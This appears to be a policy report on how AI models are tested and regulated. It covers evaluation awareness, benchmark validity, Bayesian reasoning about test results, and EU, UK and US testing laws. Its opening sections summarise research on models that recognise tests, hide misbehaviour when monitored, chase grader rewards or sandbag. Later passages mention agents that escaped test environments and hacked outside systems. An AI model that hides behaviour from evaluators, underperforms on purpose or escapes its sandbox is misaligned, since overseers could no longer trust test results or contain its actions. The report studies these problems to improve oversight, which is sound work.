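A model that doesn't mention being tested may still distinguish the test from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all of them. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The strength of the internal signal also hardly predicted which responses would mention a test.

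Training can unintentionally make the problem worse. While OpenAI was training o3 on ability tasks, before any safety training, the share of samples in which the model remarked on being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In another scenario, which tested whether the model would falsify a log, later training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

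METR was partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the kind of training developers use in their products makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe a grader rewards. A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests is therefore reassuring only if evidence from outside the tests confirms that models are behaving better.

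### What testers can do about awareness

Testers can at least publish, alongside a model's results, how often it mentioned being tested. If the rate is high enough, they may have to withhold a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model for this reason.

Testers can also build more realistic tests, but newer models will probably notice smaller flaws in them. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instead accepted that the model would recognise the test, and tried to convince it that nobody was monitoring it. They first looked for models that hid bad behaviour when they suspected monitoring, but none of 13 open-weight models reliably did so. The models either declined, out of honesty, to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. The researchers therefore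 had to create such models, mostly by instructing them to hide their behaviour.

One of these played a sales assistant instructed to hide its goal of selling no matter what. When it read a memo saying that monitoring was off, it withheld damaging facts from a customer in only 11% of runs. It often disclosed them because it suspected a trap. The researchers then trained it further on invented documents that made the memo more believable, and the rate rose to 90%. The training barely changed the rate in runs without the memo, so it had not just made the model less honest in general.

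This shows that a test can reveal behaviour that a model would otherwise hide, but not that the method would work on a model that hid its behaviour without being told to. Haroen and colleagues warn that finding nothing would not prove that the model had no hidden behaviour. The method also requires permission to train the model.

Evaluators can also check records of real use, which doesn't require fooling the model into treating a test as real. OpenAI reviewed a sample of its internal coding traffic and confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about one conversation in 10,000. An institute can't do this alone, because the developer holds the records, but it could ask the developer to run an agreed search and share the results.

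### Benchmarks and their labels

A test can measure the wrong thing even without cheating or sandbagging. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

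The choice of questions can distort a result in ways that are hard to see from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. But the rankings from benchmarks with the same safety label were often only weakly similar. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model, so a buyer may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

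Officials shouldn't treat two benchmarks as interchangeable when their results agree only weakly, although both may be sound tests of different aspects of safety. An institute can check agreement between its own tests in the same way whenever it has results for enough models. Bean and colleagues also recommend that testers separately measure any unrelated skill the task requires, such as following a strict answer format.

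### Tests that top out

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, as happened with the cyber range Zero Energy. A saturated test makes progress look slower than it is. Most of METR's original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged the set, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

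Testers can spot saturation by counting the tasks that the best model still fails. If only a few remain, testers need harder tasks, which are expensive to write and take humans a long time to attempt. In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its title describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

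The open-ended tasks also showed that a long time horizon on checkable tasks, as in the older results, can overstate what a model can do in work that needs judgement. Software can check the answers to most coding tasks, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had already found that its agents' results dropped substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

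Even when scores are well below a test's maximum, equal gains in score don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score usually means a better model but doesn't show how much better. A rise from 0% to 5% on a test of complete attacks may matter more than one from 60% to 90%, because the model has gone from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

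### Leaked questions and changed models

Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model saw the questions in training. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. If a model gets 80% on the published questions and 60% on the new ones, and people find both sets equally hard, the model has probably memorised some of the answers. The usual remedy is to use private questions, as AISI and NIST do. To keep its tasks private, METR runs them on open-weight models only through providers that agree to keep no data.

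Results also go out of date when outsiders build a better scaffold or the developer updates the model. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* contains new assessments of biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities. An institute could run a short set of tasks after each update and repeat the full test if the scores change.

### From a score to real harm

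AISI states that its evaluations do not capture everything that will determine a model's real-world impact. As with the cyber ranges, much depends on the attackers and on how well their targets defend themselves.

Suppose ten criminal groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so that on average one attack succeeds every ten years. A test shows that a new model doubles each group's chance to 2%, which would raise the average to two successes in ten years if nothing else changed. But the model also makes an attempt cheaper, so 40 groups a year now try, and the average rises to eight. Better defences might then halve each group's chance and bring the average down to four. The test measured the model's effect on each group's chance of success, but not the increase in attempts or the better defences.

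Evaluators can show how much of the risk a test covers by marking which steps of the risk model they tested, which they estimated and which they left out. They can also compare their forecasts with what happens. If models have passed a test of a dangerous capability for a year and nobody has reported the expected kind of attack, some other step is probably holding attackers back, or the attacks are going unnoticed. Intelligence agencies and security firms may be able to tell which.

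### Claims that a test can support

| Claim | Support from a test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task with these tools | Strong | It did the task, provided that someone has ruled out cheating |
| This attack gets past the safeguards | Strong | One working example is enough for the version tested |
| Model A is better than model B at these tasks | Strong | Both had the same conditions, and the gap is larger than chance explains |
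| The model can't do this task | Weak | Better elicitation may succeed, or the model may have held back |
| The model will behave this well with real users | Weak | It may have recognised the test, and real situations vary more |
| The model is good at everything the benchmark's label covers | Weak | The questions may depend on a different skill |
| The model will cause a certain number of attacks | None | The number also depends on attackers and defences |
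| The model is safe | None | No test covers every use, user and later change |

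## Deciding what to do on the strength of the evidence

Officials use test results to decide, for example, whether to ask a developer to delay a release, warn banks and hospitals, or propose a law. Even if they agree on what a test found, they may disagree about what to do because they differ over how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

### Two meanings of "evidence-based"

Hardly anyone opposes basing AI policy on evidence, but people disagree about what that requires. Some think governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives examples of this view. Governor Gavin Newsom of California appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. The same year, 17 researchers argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard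 before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

Others think evidence-based policy means that governments should gather more evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 19 other scholars, several of them among the 17, argued for this in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a shortage doesn't paralyse governments. The scholars want companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks. They want outsiders to test models before release and publish the results, along with how much time and access they had. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and they want governments to collect reports of harm after release.

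Bommasani pointed out that standards of evidence vary between fields. Health policymakers often rely on randomised trials, while economic policymakers accept forecasts. An official who insisted on trials for AI would have very little evidence beyond a few uplift studies.

### Whether demands for evidence are a way to delay

Casper and colleagues argue that if governments require strong evidence before they act, they may never get it. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect risks that are hidden or new. It will also remain short of evidence if it uses that shortage as a reason not to require disclosure.

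Casper and colleagues also argue from history. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print these statements beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and ask the reader to guess which is which.

The resemblance proves little, because people ask for more evidence in much the same way whether or not the danger is real. In all the main cases, the danger turned out to be real. Estimating how often this happens when an industry demands proof would also require cases where the feared harm never came, and Casper and colleagues give none.

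In the tobacco and oil cases, moreover, the evidence existed, but companies hid or disputed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of the veto, recounts that studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and that the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. These cases are therefore a strong argument for compulsory disclosure and independent research, but a weaker one for restricting a product when nobody has good evidence. AI developers hold evidence that others lack, such as records of how people use their models, though Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

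*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a related worry, that industry captures regulators by flooding them with technical information. It examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. It found little sign that public comments alone let industry capture the process.

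This only partly answers Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with what companies disclose and which research they fund. Public comments also leave out private meetings. And a company that wants delay doesn't need to submit much evidence, because it can say that the existing evidence is too weak.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their 2024 article didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make an argument wrong. The later *Science* article lists many of them and recommends more disclosure and testing by the same industry.

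The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. Their 15 proposals, which include model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting, overlap heavily with what Bommasani and the other scholars want.

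Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the burden on companies. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is fair for a form that a company fills in once. An independent assessment that delays a release by 20 business days is a much larger burden, so a government still needs some reason to think the results will be worth the delay.

### Marginal risk

People who want governments to hold back often appeal to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a framework for assessing marginal risk in open-weight models, and found that the research of the time was insufficient to assess it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), the investor Martin Casado argued that governments should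 keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a podcast from his firm, a16z, adds that existing criminal and consumer law should still apply to people who break it using AI. Casado told Fortune (2024) that a venture capitalist is clearly biased and shouldn't drive the conversation.

The best argument for considering marginal risk is that a government should judge a rule by the harm it would prevent. If dangerous instructions are easy to find online, forcing a model to refuse to give them will inconvenience honest chemists and barely slow down a poisoner. The same effort might prevent more harm if the government spent it on checks at the firms that sell the ingredients. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is also easier to measure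 than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics. An uplift study measures part of marginal risk directly.

But a marginal risk that nobody has measured may not be small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Nobody is required to make these comparisons, so governments that wait for them may wait indefinitely. For the risk of an AI system escaping human control, there may be no earlier level of risk to compare with.

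The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that already contains the riskiest models on the market. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some attack by 10% over the model before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would reveal the cumulative increase.

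Officials should also ask for the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Some developers go further and compare themselves with their competitors. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 companies with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such comparisons. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably assess a competitor's safeguards. They also find it hard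 to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower standards because a rival had killed more passengers.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 87.5%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 75%, so each can say that its work adds only 12.5 percentage points to the risk. That may be a dilemma for a company, which controls only its own models. A government can make a rule for all three, so it should consider the whole 87.5%.

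### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks often emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks.

Bommasani and colleagues propose to ease the dilemma partly by widening what counts as evidence to include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example shows that demanding observed harm can be unreasonable. But it makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because nobody has a theory of what an AI model will do that is as good as physicists' well-tested theory of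 nuclear explosions.

They also use history to show that waiting has a downside. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security years earlier, but the flaws persisted as the internet became a commercial network, and fixing them became much harder.

Their main proposal is to "trust but verify". The state would rely on companies' expertise but require them to publish information about their safety practices and tests. It would also collect reports of harm once models are in use, and protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, who can check what companies say. Each measure would produce evidence for later decisions, and the state could adopt it without first settling how dangerous AI is.

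California's SB 53, passed in 2025, put much of this approach into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, reviews how the state should carry out the law. According to the report, risks that were once hypothetical had been documented by November 2026: models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It discloses that two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

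Testing a model reduces risk only if someone acts on the results. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, objects that the law doesn't require companies to mitigate the risks they find. Evidence can also arrive too late to be useful. By the time others had re-examined the records of the laboratory trial with novices, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Officials can reduce this delay by agreeing, before a test starts, how they will respond to each possible result.

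### How a result should change a probability

Officials can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a test result should change their minds. The figures in this example are invented. Before the test, officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would eventually cause a particular severe harm if the developer released it without extra precautions. The test flags 70% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones.

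If the test comes back positive, the probability that the model is dangerous is:

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.07 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 44%

If it comes back clean, the probability is:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.03 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 3.6%

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would be safe. The test would give a positive result for 70 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, so most of the models that test positive would be safe. The other 840 would test negative, and 30 of those would be dangerous.

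The starting probability, called the prior, matters as much as the test:

| Probability before the test | After a clean result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 75% |

An official who initially estimates the risk at 2% and sees a positive result should raise that estimate to 12.5%, the same figure that an official who started at 30% should reach after a clean result. Two reasonable people can therefore accept the same test and still disagree, and they would do better to discuss their priors than the score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without AI from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, which gives them a starting point.

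The test's error rates are also uncertain, because nobody has a large set of models known to be dangerous with which to measure how many it catches. Researchers can train models to hide an ability, as AISI did in its sandbagging experiment, but these are only stand-ins for dangerous models. If the test catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 70%, a model with a clean result still has a 6.9% probability of being dangerous, nearly twice the probability at 70%.

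A second clean result would lower the 3.6% to about 1.2%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests miss the danger because the testers used the same weak scaffold, the second adds almost no evidence. A different kind of test, or a test by a different team, usually adds more than a repeat of the first.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap, simple tasks, because a model that clearly fails them is unlikely to manage the real task. Its example is HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the vulnerable code. Failing such a test is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing it is that a model is dangerous. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and half of safe ones pass an easy test. If the initial probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, failing the test lowers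 it to 1.1%, while passing raises it to only 17%. The test is therefore useful for deciding which models need no further work, but it is a poor basis for deciding which ones to restrict.

### Acting or waiting

Whether to take a precaution depends on its cost and the harm it would prevent, as well as the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would cause £40 billion of harm and a precaution would prevent three-quarters of it, or £30 billion. On average, the precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than £30 billion multiplied by the probability that the model is dangerous.

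| Cost of the precaution | Worthwhile above | After a clean result (3.6%) | After a positive result (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.6 billion | 2% | Act | Act |
| £6 billion | 20% | Don't act | Act |
| £15 billion | 50% | Don't act | Don't act |

The test changes the decision only in the middle row. Officials facing the cheap precaution could have adopted it without testing, and those facing the most expensive one should have looked for a cheaper alternative or a better test.

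Officials also have to choose when to act. Suppose a model that tests positive has a 44% chance of being dangerous, and a better test will be ready in six months. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing £30 billion of harm in that time, leaving the model unrestricted would cost about £1.3 billion on average. That is slightly more than the £1 billion cost of restricting it for six months, and officials could lift the restriction if the better test cleared the model. If the first test had been negative, leaving the model unrestricted would cost only about £0.1 billion on average, so the restriction wouldn't be worthwhile.

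The cost of waiting depends largely on whether people can stop or repair the harm once it begins. If early damage gave a government enough warning to prevent nine-tenths of the total, leaving the model unrestricted would cost about £0.13 billion even after a positive result. The cost would be much higher if the first sign were the disaster itself.

Precautions can do lasting damage too. Delaying a model may delay medical research, and a badly designed law may stay in force for decades. Officials therefore have reason to prefer measures they can easily reverse. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for monitoring AI systems, includes a rule with reversible steps for a system that looks up information. The rule changes nothing when the probability of risk is low, switches off an unreliable source when it is higher, and above 90% also requires two approved sources to agree before the system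 may give a confident answer. *CENTRY* argues that the strongest step is justified before anyone knows whether the system's answer was wrong, partly because the step can be reversed.

Bommasani and colleagues cite the British government's Stern Review of climate change as a large-scale example of acting under uncertainty. The review estimated that inaction would cost at least 5% of GDP a year in the long run, and perhaps 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. The gap is so wide that the estimates could be badly wrong and cutting emissions would still be cheaper than inaction. AI policy has no comparable estimates that most experts accept.

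Critics object that such probabilities are guesswork. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it meaningless to estimate the risk from human-level AI because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. The objection is strongest for unprecedented disasters and weaker for cyberattacks, where past data are plentiful. But officials who refuse to give a number still have to decide. An official who rejects a £6 billion precaution is acting as if the probability were below 20%, and might as well state that assumption. A sensible way to handle the uncertainty is to try a range of priors and see whether the decision changes.

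The arithmetic also becomes less helpful as the possible harm grows. If the harm were £40 trillion, the £6 billion precaution would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.02%. It would take six independent clean results in a row to bring a starting probability of 10% below that level. Almost no realistic amount of testing could justify going without the precaution, and a sceptic could fairly reply that any sufficiently frightening story would justify any expense. For harms on this scale, the argument has to be about whether the danger is plausible and whether the precaution would prevent it.

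### Who must prove what

The same test results can lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law lets a developer release a model only after showing that the chance of danger is below 1%. Even a model with a clean result fails, because it still has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. If instead the government can restrict a model only after showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, a model with a positive result can still be released, because its chance of being dangerous is 44%. Under either rule, the test result doesn't change the decision.

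The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If the government has to prove danger, a developer may be better off not knowing about it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that when engineers record possible defects in emails, an opposing lawyer may later use those emails. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to test, but also a reason to choose tests that its model will pass. An independent tester is useful under either rule because it can look for dangers the developer would rather not find and choose tests the model might fail.

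A government can set a different burden of proof for each measure. It could require a test or an incident report on fairly slight evidence, but demand more before delaying a release and the most before banning a model. European Union law already tends to support this approach. According to Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work for the European Commission, the principle of proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly out of proportion to its benefits. A regulator must be able to justify even a demand for a test on these terms. EU law also contains the precautionary principle, which in their view strongly favours continuing to test until the risk estimate is reliable enough.

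In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. This decision was easier because the company could still release the model with the safeguards in place. A rule that blocked release whenever there was doubt would have much greater downsides.

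The case for putting the burden on the developer is strongest when the developer wants to do something irreversible, such as publish a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below that level. That is a reasonable way to use scarce testers, but the frontier moves, so a model that qualifies for lighter measures in 2027 may be more dangerous than anything available in 2025.

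### Evidence from outside the test

Officials also need to know what is happening in the real world, starting with incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, lists several from ten weeks of summer 2026, including agents that broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. A single confirmed case can show that a model will do this to real people, which a simulated test leaves in doubt.

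Incident reports should include near misses. In AISI's July incident, a software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code, so a database limited to completed harms might have left the incident out. Officials also need to know how much people use a model, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a far higher rate than ten in a billion.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety when the record is short. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. If the flights are treated as independent trials, nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

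Threat intelligence, information about who might attack and how, helps officials estimate the prior and the size of the harm. A model's ability to assist with a biological weapon matters more if a capable group is trying to make one, and less if every known group lacks the materials. Officials need to ask how old and how direct such information is, since outsiders usually can't check it. They also need a current account of the defences, including how quickly hospitals install security updates.

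Such information can change which precaution is best as well as whether to take one. In November 2026, for example, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Restricting the newest closed model would have done little to stop the attackers who used open ones. Fixing the familiar weaknesses that the attackers exploited would have protected people whichever model they used.

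## Making testing a legal and routine duty

Officials can consider test results only if testers get access to the model, which in Britain and the United States still depends on the developer's agreement. In August 2026, the European Union gained powers to enforce its law on developers, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create such powers in the United States. These arrangements differ in who must submit a model and when, who tests it and with what access, and what happens after a bad result.

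### What voluntary access was worth in September 2026

AISI cannot compel a developer to submit a model, and it cannot delay a release. It still tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 because developers gave it access voluntarily. They had a reason to cooperate, since they got expert help finding weaknesses, but they could stop at any time.

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quoted a senior official's defence of it, that "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters,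 2026) gave a more practical reason, that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. By Kelly's count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

According to The Straits Times, The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the White House had reversed its decision. These are the dates of the newspaper reports, so the restriction itself may have lasted longer. Even 17 days is more than twice as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AISI could still test the public versions, and its October study of simulated attacks included Opus 5.5. But customers had been using that model since its launch, so attackers could already exploit any weakness AISI found.

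A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, but it would struggle to make a Californian company hand over a model it had not yet offered in Britain, especially if the American government objected. The company could also launch late in Britain, or not at all. A government's power to compel testing therefore depends largely on how much companies value access to its market, which gives the EU more leverage than Britain. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was preparing tougher security measures and a call for international regulation.

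### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for testing cyber abilities:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
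2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing has reached that level.
3. If it has, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

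The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for this period in their release plans.

When a model scores high on the benchmark, defenders get early access to it, but the order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence or permit. Early access is a sensible response to a cyber danger because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. It would work less well for biological weapons, which the benchmark doesn't cover, because defences against them take much longer to build.

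The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. Stanciuc reported on 4 August that they had finished on time and that talks about the next steps were under way (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

The process may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray described the framework as "voluntary in form", while noting the government-managed review before release. A developer might reasonably prefer a binding law, under which it would at least know what the government can demand and how to appeal.

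### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

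Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

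The Commission can use these powers to evaluate a model when a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Act leaves routine testing to developers and, under the Code of Practice, to the external evaluators they appoint.

A developer that signs the Code must use qualified external evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

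Both exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could abuse them. Under the first, the developer initially judges whether its new model is as safe as an older one, which is something an outside test should establish. The second exception will apply often if few evaluators exist, and developers have little reason to help train more of them. The Commission could limit the abuse by publishing how often each company uses the exceptions. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

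### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
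- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- send the same office summaries of the risks from using models internally.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require outside testing, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that it used none. The law also doesn't let the state block a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million.

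Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's law sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting an incident, at 72 hours. Such laws could make it easier to introduce compulsory testing later, because they establish which companies are covered and where reports should go. But a state with no testers of its own still depends on what companies choose to measure.

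### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the bills on 4 December. None has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

None of the three would override stronger state laws either, a change from the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

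The July version of FRONTIER sorted developers into three tiers, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to publish reports on its models and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also needed a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Those that reached $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures, roughly five companies, also had to retain a licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

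Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

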